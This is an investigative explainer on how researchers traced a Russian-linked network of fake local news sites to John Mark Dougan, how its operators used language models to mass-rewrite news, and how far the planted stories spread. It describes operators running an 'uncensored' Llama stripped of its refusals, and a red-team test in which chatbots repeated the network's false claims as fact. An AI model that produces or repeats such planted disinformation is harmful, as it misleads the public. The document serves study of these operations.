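# NewsGuard's mapping of John Mark Dougan's network of fake local news sites

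## Dougan, DC Weekly and the researchers who traced them

John Mark Dougan is a former Florida sheriff's deputy who lives in Moscow. In May 2024 NewsGuard, a New York company that rates the reliability of news websites, linked him to 167 websites in a report by its analyst McKenzie Sadeghi, *The Fugitive Florida Deputy Sheriff Who Became a Kremlin Disinformation Impresario* (2024). Many of the sites had names that would suit an American local newspaper, such as the Chicago Chronicle or the Boston Times. Much of their content was ordinary news that their operators had copied from real outlets and rewritten with a large language model. The sites also carried false stories, many of them about corruption in Ukraine. Journalists use the term "pink slime", after a cheap filler in ground beef, for websites that look like neutral local news outlets but have ties to a partisan group or a hostile government.

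Researchers at Clemson University had connected one of the sites, DC Weekly, with Dougan more than five months before NewsGuard published its findings. By the time NewsGuard published, the BBC, the New York Times and the cybersecurity company Recorded Future had also written about him or his sites.

### Dougan before the websites

Dougan, a former Marine, worked for the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County and later ran a web forum, PBSOTalk, where he and others posted anonymous complaints about local officials. The officials accused him of publishing the home addresses of 14,000 police officers, judges and others in the county. He says he found a flaw in a county database and hacked nothing. He also invented a Russian hacker, BadVolf, to release illegally recorded phone calls under another name, and according to Sadeghi, local news stations believed BadVolf was a real person in Moscow.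 FBI agents saw through the persona and searched Dougan's home in March 2016. He fled to Moscow that year and received asylum, and Florida prosecutors later charged him with wiretapping and extortion. Since then he has appeared regularly in Russian state media, including on RT, which has made a documentary about him and put him on air as a geopolitical analyst.

### How Clemson reached DC Weekly

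Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, of Clemson's Media Forensics Hub in South Carolina, began with a claim that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had spent $1.1 million at Cartier in New York. Social media users were sharing it in early October 2023. In *Infektion's Evolution*, Linvill and Warren (2023) traced it to a YouTube video of 30 September, the only one its account had ever posted. In the video, a woman said she had been an intern at Cartier, that Zelenska had got her fired, and that she had kept a copy of the receipt. The Italian news site Open soon identified her as a student and salon manager in St Petersburg.

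By then the story had spread. A news page in Burkina Faso ran it on 2 October, and within hours several other African sites did too, including The Nation in Nigeria, which listed it alongside sponsored content. More than three dozen Russian outlets then reported it, citing The Nation. Linvill and Warren call this narrative laundering, which means passing a false story through a series of outlets until its origin is hidden. They name its stages after those of money laundering. In "placement" someone first posts the story, in "layering" it moves towards more credible outlets, and in "integration" credible sources and real users take it up.

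Integration is the hard part when the only evidence is one video, and mainstream Western media were fact-checking the Cartier claim by 5 October. The one outlet with an apparently American audience on which Linvill and Warren found the story was DC Weekly. Its "About Us" page described a weekly paper more than twenty years old, which had never existed. None of its seventeen listed writers appeared to be genuine. The Cartier story carried the byline of Jessica Devlin, supposedly a celebrated correspondent, beside a photograph of the real author Judy Batalion. (Linvill and Warren also caught the site using AI to rewrite articles from Fox News.)

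The researchers then tried to find out who ran DC Weekly. Its domain, dcweekly.org, had gone inactive in late 2018. When it came back in April 2021, it pointed to an IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet, which it shared with a group of other domains. All of them had ties to Dougan: his personal site badvolf.com, the Palm Beach forum, two sites that sold his books, and a security business called Falcon Eye Tech. Commercial hosts often put unrelated websites on one address, so a shared address alone is weak evidence of a connection, but it is hard to explain why a stranger's newspaper would share one only with Dougan's projects.

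Other evidence supported the same conclusion. An early Whois record, the public record of a domain's owner, listed "Mark Dugan". DC Weekly and Falcon Eye Tech also shared a TLS certificate, a file that secures a site's connections, which suggests that one operator ran both. The first author account on each site was named Devlin. The Whois entry is the weakest of this evidence because a registrant can type in any name. The certificate is better evidence because whoever obtains one normally has to show control of every domain it covers.

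Linvill and Warren published on 15 December 2023 and did not claim to be first. A footnote credits Kyle Ehmke, a threat-intelligence researcher, with pointing out the same connections in a series of Twitter threads. The BBC journalist Mike Wendling also covered Dougan and DC Weekly that month.

The technical traces show that Dougan's machines and accounts were behind the site when it restarted in 2021, but not who made the Cartier video two years later or who paid for it. For the Russian side of the operation, Linvill and Warren relied on other signs, such as the woman's home in St Petersburg and the site's repeated use of known Russian propagandists, and they wrote only of "likely links" to the Russian government.

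NewsGuard had found DC Weekly independently a few weeks before. In late November 2023, Sadeghi was doing a routine scan for Russian disinformation when she saw an article there, again by "Jessica Devlin", about a Ukrainian battalion recruiting in France. She worked as a journalist in Washington and had never heard of the paper. Clemson's work, as she says herself, led from the site to Dougan. She contacted him over WhatsApp, and he denied any connection with DC Weekly.

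### From one site to a network

The New York Times counted at least five such sites on 7 March 2024, in an article that the Hawaii Tribune-Herald also ran as *Spate of mock news sites with Russian ties pop up in US* (2024). The Clemson report had evidently not deterred the operators. After it came out, Russian stories began to appear on Clear Story News, a site dating from October, and newer outlets followed. The Chicago Chronicle and the New York News Daily were both created on 18 January, and the Miami Chronicle went online on 26 February, claiming to have delivered Florida's news since 1937.

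The Times, citing researchers and officials, linked the sites to the remnants of Yevgeny Prigozhin's media empire. His "troll factory", the Internet Research Agency, interfered in the 2016 American election. The evidence for this link is weaker than the evidence for the link to Dougan. Recorded Future's analysts later reported finding no evidence of it beyond the sites' promotion of the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a supposed human rights group that Prigozhin had financed.

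DC Weekly published a rebuttal two days after the Times article. Williams, of the fact-checking site Logically Facts, noted that the Miami Chronicle ran the same text, which described the owner as an American citizen. Recorded Future interpreted it as Dougan's statement that he owned the new domains and that they were not a Russian operation. Dougan continued to deny to Sadeghi that he had anything to do with them.

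In April Microsoft described how the false stories spread. A supposed whistleblower or citizen journalist makes an accusation in a video, and websites with no visible connection to one another then report it. Microsoft calls the Russian operation that works this way Storm-1516. The name refers to the people who plant the stories, so it covers more than Dougan's websites.

Recorded Future named the network CopyCop on 9 May, in *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024). The company sells "threat intelligence", or information about hackers, online fraud and influence campaigns, to more than 1,700 businesses and government bodies. Its research division, the Insikt Group, had identified the network in early March and credited Clemson with the original discovery. Its analysts also found that the sites' pages contained an analytics tracker, which is code that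 reports visits to a server run by the site's operator. The server's address was under falconeye.tech, the domain of the security business in the Clemson report, and the analysts worked out that it was counting visitors to twelve sites.

They also found a Moscow server that hosted the Boston Times and had earlier hosted bbc-uk.news, a counterfeit BBC site. An archived copy of the counterfeit from January 2024 includes an article smearing Wendling, the BBC reporter who had written about Dougan the month before. It is hard to see how this served Russian foreign policy. A personal grudge explains it better, and Dougan had a history of using fake websites against people he disliked, including his former employers.

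Recorded Future judged that the network was "very likely" run from Russia, but considered direction or support from the Russian government only a "realistic possibility". The company has a commercial interest in the subject, since it advises election officials and newspapers to use its products, among other measures. Still, readers can check much of the evidence because the report lists the domains, certificates and server address.

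Sadeghi's report followed on 29 May. It included a much longer list of sites, months of messages with Dougan, and another kind of technical clue. The sites in the network used the same nameservers, which direct traffic for a domain, at the internet company Cloudflare. Antibot4Navalny, an anonymous group of volunteers that tracks Russian influence operations, noted that such an overlap most likely meant that one account had registered the domains, though it was not proof.

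Recorded Future published a further report, *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders*, on 24 June 2024. It reported 120 new websites and described the operators as "suspected to include" Dougan, more guarded wording than NewsGuard's. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) attributed at least 300 sites to the network for that year alone.

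### NewsGuard's quarrel with Dougan

Tracking fake news sites is NewsGuard's ordinary business. Steven Brill, a journalist and media entrepreneur, and Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of the Wall Street Journal, launched the company in 2018. Its analysts score news sites from 0 to 100 and keep a catalogue of false claims in circulation. It sells this material to advertisers who do not want their brands on hoax sites, to AI developers who want to keep falsehoods out of their models' answers, and to governments. NewsGuard also had a history with Dougan, which began nine months before Sadeghi saw DC Weekly.

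On 22 February 2023 NewsGuard published *One Year, 50 Films*, a report on RT films circulating on YouTube despite the platform's ban on Russian state media. Maitland, Roache and Tewa (2023) counted more than 250 uploads on over 100 channels. YouTube had removed 81 of the uploads by the day before publication. Dougan was a minor figure in the report, named as the uploader of one film, which blamed Ukraine for missile strikes on civilians and had drawn 19,000 views on his channel. Brill later wrote that most of Dougan's RT-financed videos disappeared within days of the report, including one from December 2021 about nonexistent American bioweapons laboratories in Ukraine. Russian officials had cited that film to justify the invasion.

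Two days after the report came out, shortly before seven in the morning, a man rang Brill's unlisted home number. He said he was from the FBI and was investigating Russian videos on YouTube, and asked to visit Brill. Brill was suspicious and told him to put the request in an email. On 28 February, what seemed to be the same man left a voicemail that mentioned Brill's daughter and said Brill would die before long. On 10 March, Dougan posted a half-hour YouTube video that accused NewsGuard of censoring people for the American government. In it he played a recording of the first call and showed Brill's house from the air. The same day, FBI agents told Brill they had traced both calls to Dougan in Moscow.

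More than a year later, Dougan admitted to Sadeghi that he had posed as the agent. He said he had wanted to see how readily Brill would cooperate with a federal agency. NewsGuard does have government customers, and YouTube did take down films after NewsGuard's analysts asked about them. But NewsGuard denies the accusation that it acted for the government or put pressure on YouTube, and Dougan's recording does not show that it did. In the recording, Brill offers to help someone he believes might be from the FBI.

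All this gave NewsGuard a conflict of interest in writing about Dougan's websites. It was investigating a man who had threatened its co-chief executive, and it was promoting a report and a book that would both benefit if he looked more dangerous. The report of 29 May carried a long excerpt from the book, Brill's *The Death of Truth*, which went on sale on 4 June. NewsGuard's press release, *Details of Burgeoning Network of Kremlin Propagandist* (2024), advertised the two together.

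NewsGuard hid none of this. Sadeghi writes that she knew nothing of the calls when she found DC Weekly, and learned of them only after Dougan dropped a hint and Brill showed her his manuscript. But in its press release, NewsGuard claims more than her evidence supports. It says that Dougan orchestrated the network, lives "under Kremlin protection" and has links to state actors. Sadeghi says that she looked for concrete proof of Russian financing or control and did not find it. She argues that he could hardly have done so much in Russia without the state's support. That is a reasonable inference, and researchers can now check it against the files from Dougan's devices that hackers published in November 2026.

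Clemson and Recorded Future both attributed DC Weekly and its sister sites to Dougan before NewsGuard did, so this main attribution does not depend on NewsGuard. Sadeghi cites a longer list of organizations in support, but it overstates the number of separate investigations, since the New York Times and Logically Facts both relied on Clemson for the link. The technical work that was clearly independent of NewsGuard came from Clemson, Recorded Future and, for four sites it found on Russian IP addresses, the European Commission. NewsGuard's conflict matters more for the claims that came from NewsGuard alone, especially those based on Dougan's private messages to Sadeghi.

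## The Chicago Chronicle: how NewsGuard tied a site to Dougan

When the Chicago Chronicle appeared in January 2024, Linvill and Warren had already published the technical traces that connected DC Weekly with Dougan. The new site left fewer such traces and lasted only a few weeks. Sadeghi linked the site to Dougan mainly because it resembled DC Weekly and because of what he told her about it.

### A story about Pfizer

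The original Chicago Chronicle ran from 1895 until 1907, when it closed for lack of money. Faerseth (2024), of Logically Facts, looked at archived copies of ChicagoChron.com, the website that took over the name, and found no editor listed and an empty "About us" section. In February the site ran an article headed "Controversial Pfizer Vaccine Trials on Children Raise Concerns In Ukraine". The article claimed that more than 40 Ukrainian children had died in a secret trial in Kyiv, and that a Pfizer employee there, Anna Sakhno, had exposed it.

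The evidence was a YouTube video in which a woman calling herself Sakhno said she was a senior assistant scientist at Pfizer's Kyiv laboratory. She said the company had been testing a COVID-19 vaccine for children, "C6160b", in the city's hospitals since December 2023. She claimed that patients and nurses thought it was a flu vaccine, but that President Volodymyr Zelensky knew the truth. She gave a death rate of 4 percent and a hospitalization rate of 2 percent, which would mean twice as many children died as were hospitalized. Myth Detector's *Disinformation that 40 children died in Ukraine as a result of vaccination* traced the video to an account called Pastor 89, which had joined YouTube on 3 February and had posted nothing else by 19 February.

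Pfizer told NewsGuard that Sakhno "is not a Pfizer colleague", according to NewsGuard's *Pravda en.com* (2024), a review of a Russian-aligned site that repeated the story. A Pfizer representative told Faerseth that the vaccine did not exist and that the company had no research operations in Kyiv. Pfizer was still looking after patients in older Ukrainian trials but had stopped recruiting new patients when the war began in 2022.

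The story spread much as the Cartier story had. Russian outlets cited the Chicago Chronicle as their source, and state television covered the claim. Sadeghi found more than 50 pro-Kremlin accounts promoting it on X, in what looked to her like a coordinated campaign.

She then wrote to Dougan that Pfizer had no record of Sakhno, and asked what he knew about the site. He replied that he was impressed and had never heard of it, but added, "I suspect the site will be nuked tomorrow". The next morning the site was offline. Faerseth, writing on 16 February, also found the page suspended.

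Sadeghi asked the domain registrar, Liquidnet, for the reason. An agent would not give one, but told her that "he has many hosted domains", about ten at that point. The agent did not name the customer or the other domains. The answer shows that whoever held ChicagoChron.com had several other domains, but it does not show that these were fake newspapers or that the customer was Dougan.

Dougan's prediction is stronger evidence. He may have taken the site down himself after NewsGuard asked about it, or the hosting company may have warned him as its customer. Or, as his message implied, whoever ran the site may have told him. In any of these cases, he was close to the operator. But NewsGuard is the only source for the exchange.

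### What links the sites to one another

Much of Sadeghi's other evidence shows that the websites had a common operator but does not by itself identify that operator. Some of it is weak evidence even for a common operator.

Similar design is the weakest evidence that two sites are connected. All the sites that the New York Times examined in March 2024 used WordPress, which is why they looked alike, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's copy of the article. But WordPress is among the most widely used tools for building websites. DC Weekly used Zeen, a theme that CodeTipi sells to anyone. The London Crier, a later site in the network, had social media buttons that still led to CodeTipi's pages, according to DW's *Did Zelenskyy buy King Charles' Highgrove House?* (2024). Two unconnected people could buy the same theme and both forget to change the buttons.

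Shared content is better evidence. Williams found identical or similar articles, with the same images, on the Boston Times, the Miami Chronicle and two other sites. Copying between unrelated sites could explain some of that, but not the registration dates. Williams dates the Boston Times to 18 January 2024, the same day as the Chicago Chronicle and the New York News Daily, although Recorded Future dates it a day later. Registering three fake city newspapers within a day or two suggests that one buyer was responsible for all of them.

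Sadeghi also relied on messages from an AI model that the operators had left at the bottom of articles. Such messages show that someone published a model's output without reading it, but plenty of unrelated spam sites do the same. The messages would be stronger evidence if the same unusual instructions appeared on several sites, since an outsider would have little reason to use those instructions.

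The shared Cloudflare nameservers fall in between. Cloudflare assigns each customer a pair from a limited pool, so unrelated customers can end up with the same pair. For that reason, Antibot4Navalny did not treat the overlap as proof. Shared nameservers are stronger evidence when the domains were also registered at nearly the same time. In January 2025, someone registered 35 domains within minutes of one another, all with names like those of American news outlets and all on one pair of nameservers. The newsletter gnidaproject, in *New John Mark Dougan's fake media network*, attributes them to Dougan, partly because his Telegram channel briefly linked to two of the sites.

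Recorded Future and the European Commission traced some of the sites to servers in Moscow, but this is weaker evidence of a link to Dougan than Sadeghi's account might suggest. Cloudflare normally hides the server behind a website, so researchers could identify it for only a few sites. The Commission's four included the Chicago Crier, a separate and later site, but not the Chicago Chronicle, which was already gone. A Moscow address rules out a newsroom in Boston or London, but many people besides Dougan could have been using it.

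### What links them to Dougan

The best technical evidence against Dougan himself is the analytics tracker on the falconeye.tech server, which Sadeghi linked to him through BadVolf.com. The server accepted data only for sites with a valid number, so someone with access to it had to add each site. A stranger could paste the tracking code into a web page to incriminate Dougan, but a frame-up is unlikely unless that person also controlled the server.

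Sadeghi writes that "nearly all" of the websites used this tracker, but the Chicago Chronicle is not on the list that Recorded Future published. The list is numbered from 1 to 12 without a gap. DC Weekly is first, Clear Story News is second, and the Miami Chronicle, which went online after the Chicago site had vanished, is third. The operator may have installed the tracker only after the Chicago site was gone, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the New York News Daily outlived the Chicago site and is also missing. The technical link between the Chicago Chronicle and Dougan is therefore indirect. The site shared a registration date and a style with the Boston Times, which used the tracker.

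Sadeghi had a different kind of evidence for the New York News Daily. One evening she opened several of the websites and read that their founder was "the visionary U.R. McKenzie". McKenzie is her first name, and "U.R." sounds like "you are". Ten minutes later the name had disappeared. NewsGuard published a screenshot from NYNewsDaily.org.

The change appeared on several sites at once, so one person or team could evidently edit them all. Whoever made it seems to have known who was investigating the sites. Dougan knew, because the investigator had been writing to him about them for weeks, but so did anyone he had told. The joke also closely fits his style. He is therefore the most likely author, though a colleague of his could have made the change.

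Dougan could also have run the sites without producing everything on them. In its 2025 report, Recorded Future attributed only "part of the network's activities" to him. NewsGuard's findings don't show, for example, that he recruited the woman who played Anna Sakhno or that he wrote her lines.

### The Highgrove hint

On 31 March 2024 Dougan sent Sadeghi another message: "Just wait until you hear that High Grove house was sold to Zelensky." Highgrove is King Charles's country house in Gloucestershire. The London Crier then reported that Zelensky had bought it for £20 million. The site claimed to date from 1863, but its domain was less than a week old when Dougan sent the message.

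The Crier's source was a YouTube video by a supposed property expert, "Sam Murphy", who cited six dismissed household staff and a former royal butler, Grant Harrold. Harrold told NewsGuard that he had never spoken to anyone about it. *NO Evidence That Volodymyr Zelenskyy Bought Highgrove House* (Malashenko, 2024), published by the fact-checking site Lead Stories, reported that the land registry listed Prince William as the owner. Russia's Channel One nevertheless broadcast the story on 4 April, citing the London Crier as a British outlet.

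Sadeghi says that after the message she made daily checks of the websites she knew about, and that the article went live three days later, which would be about 3 April. Malashenko and Recorded Future both date it to 1 April. A site's owner can put any date on an article, so the printed date does not prove when it was published. But Snopes, which traced the claim to the London Crier, says the claim went viral on X on 2 April, which is hard to reconcile with NewsGuard's timing. DW wrote that the video went up "just days before" the article, which fits a later date better, but it gave no dates for either. The most likely explanation is that Sadeghi did not yet have such a new site on her list and found the article a day or two late.

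The date of the video matters more. Malashenko gives 1 April, but two other fact-checks, SeeCheck's *Zelensky Did Not Purchase King Charles' Mansion* and Badrak's *Russian propaganda spreads fake about Zelensky's purchase of royal mansion in Britain*, give 31 March, the day of Dougan's message. If they are right, the false story may already have been public when he wrote. These dates weaken NewsGuard's claim that the message previewed something only an insider could have known.

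Even so, Dougan very probably knew someone involved in planting the story, or knew of the plan to promote it. Murphy's channel had 284 subscribers, and Badrak found that all three of its videos had gone up on the same day. It would be a remarkable coincidence if Dougan had come across one of them within hours and guessed that a NewsGuard analyst would soon hear about it. The message did not mention the London Crier, so it does not show that he ran the site. The tracker is better evidence for that, since the Crier was on Recorded Future's list.

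When Sadeghi later asked him why the story had spread so fast, he told her the Crier was a well-read paper that had been around for a very long time. He attached an AI-generated picture of a boy holding a copy.

### Denials and admissions

Dougan has denied running the sites whenever a news organization has asked. He told Sadeghi that the resemblance between the Chicago Chronicle and DC Weekly was a coincidence. He gave the New York Times the same answer by text message and phone for a profile that WLRN republished as *Once a sheriff's deputy in Florida, now a source of disinformation* (2024). He added that no Russian authority paid him and that he made his living selling security devices he had designed for a Chinese manufacturer.

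Dougan's own statements are weak evidence either way. In written answers for the same profile, he confirmed that he had once emailed Florida voters while posing as a county commissioner. He had also pretended to be a New York heir named Jessica to get secrets from an adviser to the sheriff. DC Weekly's star reporter was also named Jessica, though the name is common. Jose Lambiet, a friend of 20 years, told the Times that in January 2024 Dougan said he had created the sites. Lambiet is named and has no obvious reason to invent this, but he is only one witness.

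If Recorded Future was right to read DC Weekly's March 2024 rebuttal as Dougan's claim to own the new domains, which included the Chicago Chronicle, the rebuttal directly contradicts the denials. But in Williams's account, the text refers to an American citizen, whom the Clemson researchers identify as Dougan. This suggests that the rebuttal did not name him. If so, the admission is good evidence that the sites had one American owner, but identifying that owner as Dougan still depends on Clemson's evidence about DC Weekly.

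In October 2024, the Washington Post reported on documents from a European intelligence service that cover Dougan's work up to that August. The Post's article, which the Sun Journal in Maine reprinted, names the Chicago Chronicle among the sites whose content he was responsible for. It also says that the site's domain had been blocked, which would explain how he could predict its disappearance. Dougan told the Post that the documents must be fabrications and that he was not behind DC Weekly. He added that "hypothetically, if they were my sites", he would only be fighting fire with fire, because the West was lying about everything.

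Three months later, on 27 January 2025, Dougan spoke at a round table in Moscow. gnidaproject reports that he listed among his achievements more than 150 websites with AI-written news and a server at his home that generated almost 90,000 articles a month. He also mentioned that NewsGuard had named him "Disinformer of the Year". The newsletter compares the speech to a business pitch, and he complained about his small budget, so he had a reason to exaggerate. His count of websites is also close to NewsGuard's published count, and he may have borrowed it. But he had told Sadeghi, the Times and the Post that he had nothing to do with such a network, and he was now claiming credit for one.

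## AI-written articles on DC Weekly and related sites, and how far they spread

Dougan boasted in Moscow of almost 90,000 articles a month, but very few can have been false stories about secret vaccine trials or royal houses. NewsGuard counted only 19 significant false stories from the network between September 2023 and May 2024. Nearly everything else was rewritten news. Dougan had explained why in a 2016 social media post, quoted by Sadeghi, before he had a language model to do the rewriting. "A fake-news site is nothing without real news," he wrote. He said real stories with real photographs belonged on the front page so that the fake one would blend in.

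The operators therefore used AI mainly to make the sites look like newspapers, while people seem to have done most of the work on the planted stories. Recorded Future found the same arrangement in 2025. New sites typically sat idle or posted AI-written articles until the operators needed a site to carry a planted story.

### Rewriting the news in bulk

Much of what researchers know about the rewriting comes from text the operators carelessly left on the sites. Some sites had sections titled "Fox Politics Rewritten" and "Russian Publications Rewritten". Sadeghi also found an instruction at the bottom of an article that told the model to take "a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration". Recorded Future had found almost the same sentence in more than 90 articles on GB Geopolitics, a site aimed at British readers. Those articles were all rewrites of reports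 from two French-language outlets, La Croix and TV5Monde. The operators probably had a separate instruction for each source.

Another leftover note listed Republicans, Trump, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Russia as subjects for the model to portray favorably, and Democrats, Biden and the war in Ukraine as subjects to portray unfavorably. Image file names also revealed sources. Some on the Boston Times were in Russian, and Recorded Future matched them to headlines in the Russian outlet Gazeta.ru. File names continued to reveal sources after the network turned to conservative American ones. On 17 May 2024, two of its sites ran an Epoch Times story from the day before under two new headlines, but Recorded Future found the original headline in the image file's name.

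The sites uploaded articles every 60 minutes. Recorded Future counted more than 19,000 by March 2024, a running total that leaves out DC Weekly. Pangram Labs, a company that detects AI-written text, analysed the network for NewsGuard and found more than 50,000 articles in less than a year. Sadeghi doesn't give the share written by AI, and some of the 50,000 may be plain copies, because DC Weekly was still copying articles word for word until September 2023. Dougan's own figure is at least plausible, since 120 sites posting one article an hour would produce about 86,000 a month.

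DC Weekly attributed articles to invented journalists. It used the face of Michael Olivares, a model in Spain, for "Lucas Turner", supposedly an environmental journalist. Olivares told NewsGuard he was horrified. After fact-checkers exposed another of the journalists, "Jessica Devlin", as fake, DC Weekly announced that she had been murdered in Costa Rica, and supplied a police report and a video of a supposed friend. Her byline returned about a month later, and Dougan told Sadeghi that she was "like Jesus I suppose".

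Someone had put effort into creating Devlin, but by May 2024 the operators were generating fake reporters in bulk. Recorded Future collected 1,041 author profiles from 120 new sites. Most of the sites had exactly ten profiles, and the biographies repeated phrases such as "is an accomplished journalist". A visitor to a single site would have had little reason to notice the pattern, which is visible only across many sites.

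### From OpenAI's models to Llama

The early sites very probably used OpenAI's models. One DC Weekly article carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it, and Recorded Future found many other signs of the company's models across the network. Language models' statements about their own version are often wrong, so the notice is better evidence that the model was OpenAI's than that it was GPT-3. In June 2024 Recorded Future reported fewer traces of AI, but it still found more than 250 articles, on 58 sites, with "Special Report" and a two-digit number in the headline. Different sites gave the same story different numbers, which makes little sense for a newspaper, but a language model might add such numbers unprompted.

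Recorded Future concluded that by September 2025 the operators were probably running their own copies of Llama 3, which Meta lets anyone download, in a version without the usual refusals. In his Moscow speech that January, Dougan had complained that there were no very good models for promoting Russian news, and mentioned an "uncensored" Llama. A French television interview with him also showed a script for running models on your own machine. Recorded Future named two versions as the most likely, but this is closer to a guess because it relied partly on their popularity.

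With their own model, the operators no longer depended on an American company. But removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and the sites published passages in which the model had generated requests to clarify its task.

The planted stories also contained AI material. The Miami Chronicle published a recording in which two American officials, Victoria Nuland and James O'Brien, seemed to discuss a replacement for the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Sadeghi ran it through several detection tools she considered reliable, and they rated it unlikely to be AI-generated. But Hafiz Malik, a digital forensics expert at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, concluded that it was fabricated. He said someone had probably processed the audio afterwards to remove the traces that detectors look for. A clean result from such a tool is therefore weak evidence that a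 recording is real.

AI also wrote some of the text in the planted articles. In June 2025 Silver City News, one of the newer sites, ran an "exclusive" about Russian plans for a huge attack on Ukraine. Recorded Future noticed that the article ended with an AI model's comments on its own rewrite. When the company calls such stories human-made, it usually bases that judgment on their content and often adds "likely".

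### DC Weekly before and after AI

DC Weekly offers a rare chance to compare one propaganda site with and without AI. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren used a nearly complete record of its posts, which they had downloaded before the site was exposed in December 2023. They analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, about 94 a day.

Until 20 September, the operators copied articles word for word, largely from RT and the Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site. They changed little except the source's name, which they replaced with DC Weekly's. From about that day, DC Weekly's articles had new wording, but their facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles that other outlets had published the same day. Many of the source articles now came from Fox News and Russian state media. The GPT-3 notice appeared on the first day of the change.

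The model apparently also helped choose the news. Leftover notes contained scores for articles, with reasons for each score. A Fox News report about alleged abuses at the IRS got 75, partly because it might affect public trust in government.

After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day. The operators had cut output sharply in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before those months as their baseline. Comparing against the two slow months would have made the increase look larger.

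The most likely reason AI had this effect is that it gave the operators more articles to copy. Copying word for word was already quick and easy to automate, but it required articles that already had the right slant, and the few hyperpartisan sites the operators relied on published a limited number. With AI, they could translate Russian articles and add the slant to mainstream American ones.

The researchers also report a wider range of topics, but their main measure is of how much each article mixes topics, which is not quite the same thing. They used a statistical model that sorts vocabulary into 28 topics and estimates what share of an article belongs to each. From those shares, p₁ to p₂₈, they calculated the article's entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero when an article keeps to one topic and rises as it mixes more of them. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and it also rose with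 other numbers of topics.

This means the typical article mixed more topics. A newspaper whose articles each covered a single subject would score zero, no matter how many subjects it covered overall. The longer list of sources is better evidence that DC Weekly's coverage broadened.

A separate analysis compared articles from June and October, using a text classifier to score each one from 0 to 1 on statements such as "The text mentions guns."

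| Statement | June 2023 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Mentions crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Is international news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Is US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, which by itself would have increased news coverage of guns. When the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine, the increases for guns and crime were still sizeable. But the site had also changed its sources, and Fox News may run more crime stories than the Gateway Pundit.

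A before-and-after comparison alone generally can't separate AI's effect from that of other changes made at the same time. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that the operators may have made such changes when they adopted AI, and there was no similar site without AI for comparison. The timing makes it likely that AI contributed to the higher output, but the figure of 2.4 may also reflect other changes.

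For the survey, the researchers picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine at random from each period. They recruited 892 American adults online and kept the answers of 880. Respondents rated how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the site that published it. Articles from both periods raised agreement well above the baseline. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility ratings for the two periods differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could easily be chance (p = 0.513).

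The operators published more with no visible loss of persuasiveness, although the sample of twenty articles was small enough that a real difference could have gone unnoticed. The earlier articles were copied from established partisan outlets, so the study was comparing AI-written text with those outlets' work. Few of the thousands of posts were planted stories, so the sample probably consisted of routine slanted news. This suggests that the filler could also persuade people who read it.

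### Views of the stories and visits to the sites

There is little sign that many people read the AI-written articles. In June 2024 Recorded Future reported that those on the new sites had seen "little to no amplification on social media", except for those on one French site. NewsGuard's figures seem to conflict with this. Sadeghi reports that the 19 false stories had drawn 37.7 million views by 19 May 2024, through 122,785 posts and articles in 16 languages.

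Both findings can be true, because NewsGuard counted views of the planted stories wherever anyone repeated them, while Recorded Future examined the routine articles around them. Recorded Future's analysts agreed that the planted stories did much better. One post about Highgrove got more than 250,000 views in a day, according to its May 2024 report. The new sites drew little interest when the company examined them in June, when they were less than a month old, but older ones did not do much better. Of 35 American-themed sites registered in January 2025, only six had carried a planted story or come up on social media when Recorded Future published its report that September.

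Even the planted stories reached only a small part of their audience through the websites. Sadeghi found that posts and articles cited or mentioned the sites 7,934 times. If all of these mentions were in the 122,785 posts and articles that spread the stories, more than nine in ten of those posts and articles did not name the site.

View counts also don't measure how many people a post reached or persuaded. Platforms generally count a view when a post appears on a screen, so one person can account for several views, and many people scroll past or do not believe what they see. Neither company gave visitor numbers for the sites in its 2024 reports. The operators had been collecting those numbers with an analytics tracker, but they left it off the new sites in May 2024. Recorded Future thinks they did this for security, because its analysts had used the tracker to find the older sites.

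Some of the spread was organised. Hock (2026) writes in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* that the campaign relies partly on a network of influencers, who sometimes give it significant reach. In *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, gnidaproject discusses leaked reports on later campaigns, which it attributes to the Storm-1516 team. The reports mention 17 to 19 "counterparties" whose posts alone received millions of views, and they also track debunks and how many people those reached. Whoever wrote them had an obvious reason to make the numbers look good, and a large total may partly reflect how many accounts they had lined up.

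A few stories reached powerful people. In November 2023 DC Weekly published a false claim that Zelensky had bought two luxury yachts. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman, shared it on X on 27 November as an argument against funding Ukraine. Two weeks later J.D. Vance, then a senator, said on Steve Bannon's podcast that some people would cut Social Security so that "one of Zelensky's ministers can buy a bigger yacht", as Sadeghi recounts. Vance may have had the DC Weekly story in mind, though he spoke of a minister rather than Zelensky. Both were already arguing against aid, so the story gave them material without necessarily changing their minds.

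### Chatbots and the 19 stories

People could also come across the stories by asking a chatbot. In June 2024 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, on its 19 stories. *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) describes three prompts for each story: a neutral question, a prompt that assumed the story was true, and a prompt from a "malign actor" who openly wanted disinformation. Each chatbot received 57 prompts, which produced 570 answers in all.

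Of the chatbots' 570 answers, 152 repeated the false story as fact and 29 repeated it with a disclaimer, for a combined 32 percent. Another 245 debunked the story, and 144 were refusals. Some chatbots cited the fake local papers as sources. A third of the prompts were deliberate attempts to produce disinformation, so the 32 percent figure doesn't show how likely someone asking an honest question was to be misled. NewsGuard, which sells data on false claims to AI developers, withheld the scores of individual chatbots, saying that the problem affected the whole industry.

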